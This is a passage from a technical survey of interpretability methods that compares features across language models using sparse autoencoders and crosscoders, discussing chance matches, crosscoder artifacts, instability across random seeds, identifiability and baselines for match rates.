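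With so few tokens, rare latents can also match by chance. A latent active on 3 of 30,000 tokens will almost certainly share one of them with some equally rare latent in an unrelated dictionary of 32,768 latents, which gives a correlation of about 1/3. The keyword filter removes some of these chance matches, but two latents that share a token by chance may also share a keyword.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids the pairing step by learning one dictionary for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, gave each latent a single activity f, computed from both models' activations, and a separate decoder vector for each model, d_A and d_B. Training minimizes the errors in rebuilding both models' activations plus a penalty, summed over latents, of

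f · (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A latent counts as shared if both vectors have a substantial length, and as specific to one model if the other model's vector is close to zero. The two vectors can point in different directions, so a rotation between the models doesn't affect this classification.

Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model. Of a million latents, four to five thousand were specific to each model. Almost all the shared latents had similar directions in both models, but a few thousand had very low or negative similarity. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way. Comparing directions makes sense here because a fine-tuned model, unlike one trained separately, inherits the coordinates of its base model.

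The penalty can make shared features look specific to one model, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, pointed out. One cause is shrinkage. Suppose that a feature has strength s in one model whenever it is present, and that its latent contributes c to the reconstruction. With a penalty of weight λ, training minimizes

(s − c)² + λc

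so the best contribution is s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature with a strength of 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model gets contributions of 1.5 and 0. Its latent looks specific to the chat model even though both models have the feature.

The other cause is that the penalty is the same whether a single latent writes a feature to both models or each model has its own latent for it, with both latents active on the same inputs. A crosscoder can therefore split a shared feature into two latents that each look specific to one model.

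To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues checked whether scaling a supposedly chat-only latent let it help rebuild the base model's activations too. For Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, most of the 3,176 supposedly chat-only latents did help. The problem largely disappeared with BatchTopK, a training method that limits the number of active latents instead of penalizing their size, because two latents count twice toward the limit. The test uses the chat model's direction in the base model's stream, so models from separate training runs would need to be aligned first.

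Crosscoders can also overstate what two models share. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports this problem in a comparison between a standard language model and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Some latents counted as shared had almost exactly opposite directions in the two models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also describes a bias towards shared latents, and counters it by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. The sizes of these parts are fixed in advance, so they can't show how much the two models share. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that model-specific latents tend to activate often and have several meanings, which makes them hard to check by hand.

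A latent's decoder lengths show where it writes but not what activates it. *fmxcoders* studied crosscoders trained across the layers of one model and found that decoder lengths were spread evenly over the layers, even though only one or two layers activated each latent. Similarly, a latent in a two-model crosscoder might read a feature from one model and write whatever usually accompanies that feature to the other. One could check this by giving the encoder one model's activations at a time.

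### Two SAEs trained on the same model

Imperfect matches between models are hard to interpret because two SAEs often learn different features even from the same model. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initialization. These SAEs share a coordinate system, so their latents can be compared by direction as well as by activity. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

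These matches are far above chance, since the closest of 32,768 random directions in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.16. But many of the latents without a partner also had clear meanings, so a single SAE misses interpretable features that another one finds.

With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no partner in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a partner in each of the others, only about 1% would have none, so SAEs must find some features almost every time and others almost never.

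In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often latents reappeared across 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with the latent's own was at least 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

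The unstable latents had little effect individually. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, which more than made up for how rarely the unstable ones are active. The reconstruction and the model's predictions still changed much less than when the stable ones were removed. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned word fragments more often, with "substring" appearing in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents.

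Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in other SAEs, but the unstable latents from different SAEs occupied similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that SAEs often divide the same region of activation space in different ways. That region is large, however, and its effective dimension is about 60% of the stream's. Even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a typical direction. All the SAEs also learned from the same activations, so their directions would tend to lie where those activations vary most, whatever the features were.

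Latents with similar directions can still be active on different inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (November 2026), Karl Li tested whether matched latents have the same effect on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent's contribution from one layer, separately removed its partner's, and compared how the model's output changed. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the partners.

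All the pairs that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but in one layer of DINOv2, 41% of the pairs with cosines this high failed. Li also tried to reproduce each latent with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE, but this hardly ever worked for latents without a close partner. So even if the directions of unstable latents lie in a common subspace, another SAE may not capture when those latents are active.

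The match rate for a single model therefore depends on the SAEs and on what counts as a match:

| Model | Latents | What counts as a match | Average share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 42% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | Similar effect when removed | 12% |
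| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | Similar effect when removed | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | Similar effect when removed | 70% |

Stability also depends on the type of SAE. On GPT-2, less than 1% of latents were unstable in SAEs that penalized total activity, but these SAEs explained less of the variance than SAEs that allowed a fixed number of active latents. More training reduced the unstable share only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

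A shared random seed can hide these differences. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) introduced SAE Match, which pairs latents from different layers of one model by comparing the SAEs' weights, without using data. Paulo and Belrose think the matches it found depended on a shared seed. SAE Match also relies on the layers having the same coordinates, so it can't compare separate runs directly.

### When activations determine the dictionary

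A dictionary is identifiable if the activations determine it, except for the order and scale of its latents. When at most k features are active at once and there is no noise, this holds if any 2k feature directions are linearly independent and the data contain enough examples of enough different combinations of features. The condition involves 2k directions because two explanations of the same activations, each using k features, can differ in up to 2k directions. If those directions were linearly dependent, both explanations could fit equally well.

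Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial case in which this condition fails for some features. It had 100 features in 32 dimensions, with eight active at a time. Eighty features had generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane, where any three directions are linearly dependent. About half of the examples contained at least two of the 20 features, and the activations contained only their sum. SAEs found the generic features with nearly every seed, but latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

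Even when a dictionary is identifiable, SAE training may not find it. Paulo and Belrose point out that the training loss has many local optima, and most SAEs tested by Korznikov and colleagues recovered less than a tenth of the known features. The sparsest dictionary may also differ from the network's own features. If two features nearly always occur together, using one latent for the pair gives a sparser code than using two, even if the network uses the features separately.

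### Baselines for a match rate

If 30% of latents match between two models, the models might share 30% of their features or all of them. Telling these apart requires the match rate between two SAEs trained on the same model.

Suppose that an SAE finds feature i with probability qᵢ, independently each time and equally often in any model that has it. Two SAEs on one model then have a match rate of roughly Σqᵢ²/Σqᵢ. Between two models, only shared features can match, so the sum in the numerator covers only those. Dividing the rate between models by the rate within one model gives

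(Σ qᵢ² over shared features) / (Σ qᵢ² over all features)

With match rates of 24% between models and 30% within one model, the ratio is 80%. This estimates the share of features the models have in common, but it gives most weight to features that SAEs find reliably.

Both rates have to come from the same test, using SAEs with the same type, size and amount of training but different seeds. The 30% for Llama 3 8B comes from comparing directions, so it can't serve as a baseline for matches found by correlation.

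Lan and colleagues compared SAEs with different seeds on one model, using their own scores. SVCCA between SAEs on the same layer averaged 0.376 for Pythia-70m, but was 0.94 after filtering for a one-layer model trained on children's stories. Because these baselines differ so much, the 0.70 between the two Gemma models is hard to interpret without a baseline that compares SAEs of the same kind, with different seeds, on one of those models.

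A second baseline would be the match rate between two randomly initialized models, which would show how much of a match comes from the text and the architecture. Text is already sparse because any given word is rare, and even an untrained transformer passes on information about which token it received. SAEs on two untrained models could therefore each have a latent for "Tuesday", and those latents would match although neither model had learned anything.

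As a related control, Lan and colleagues compared SAEs on the trained Pythia-70m with SAEs on a randomized copy. The scores were very low, and only about 1% of pairs passed the filters. However, they had trained these SAEs on much less text than the public ones, and in comparisons using such SAEs, usually only 2% to 4% of pairs passed even when both models were trained. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on a single untrained GPT-2. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although the automatic descriptions could still score well.

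That result shows that training gives a model directions that SAEs can find repeatedly. It doesn't provide the baseline for matching latents by correlation, because two latents with different directions can still respond to the same word. Matches between trained models are good evidence of shared learned features if their rate is far above the rate for untrained models and close to the rate for two SAEs trained on the same model.
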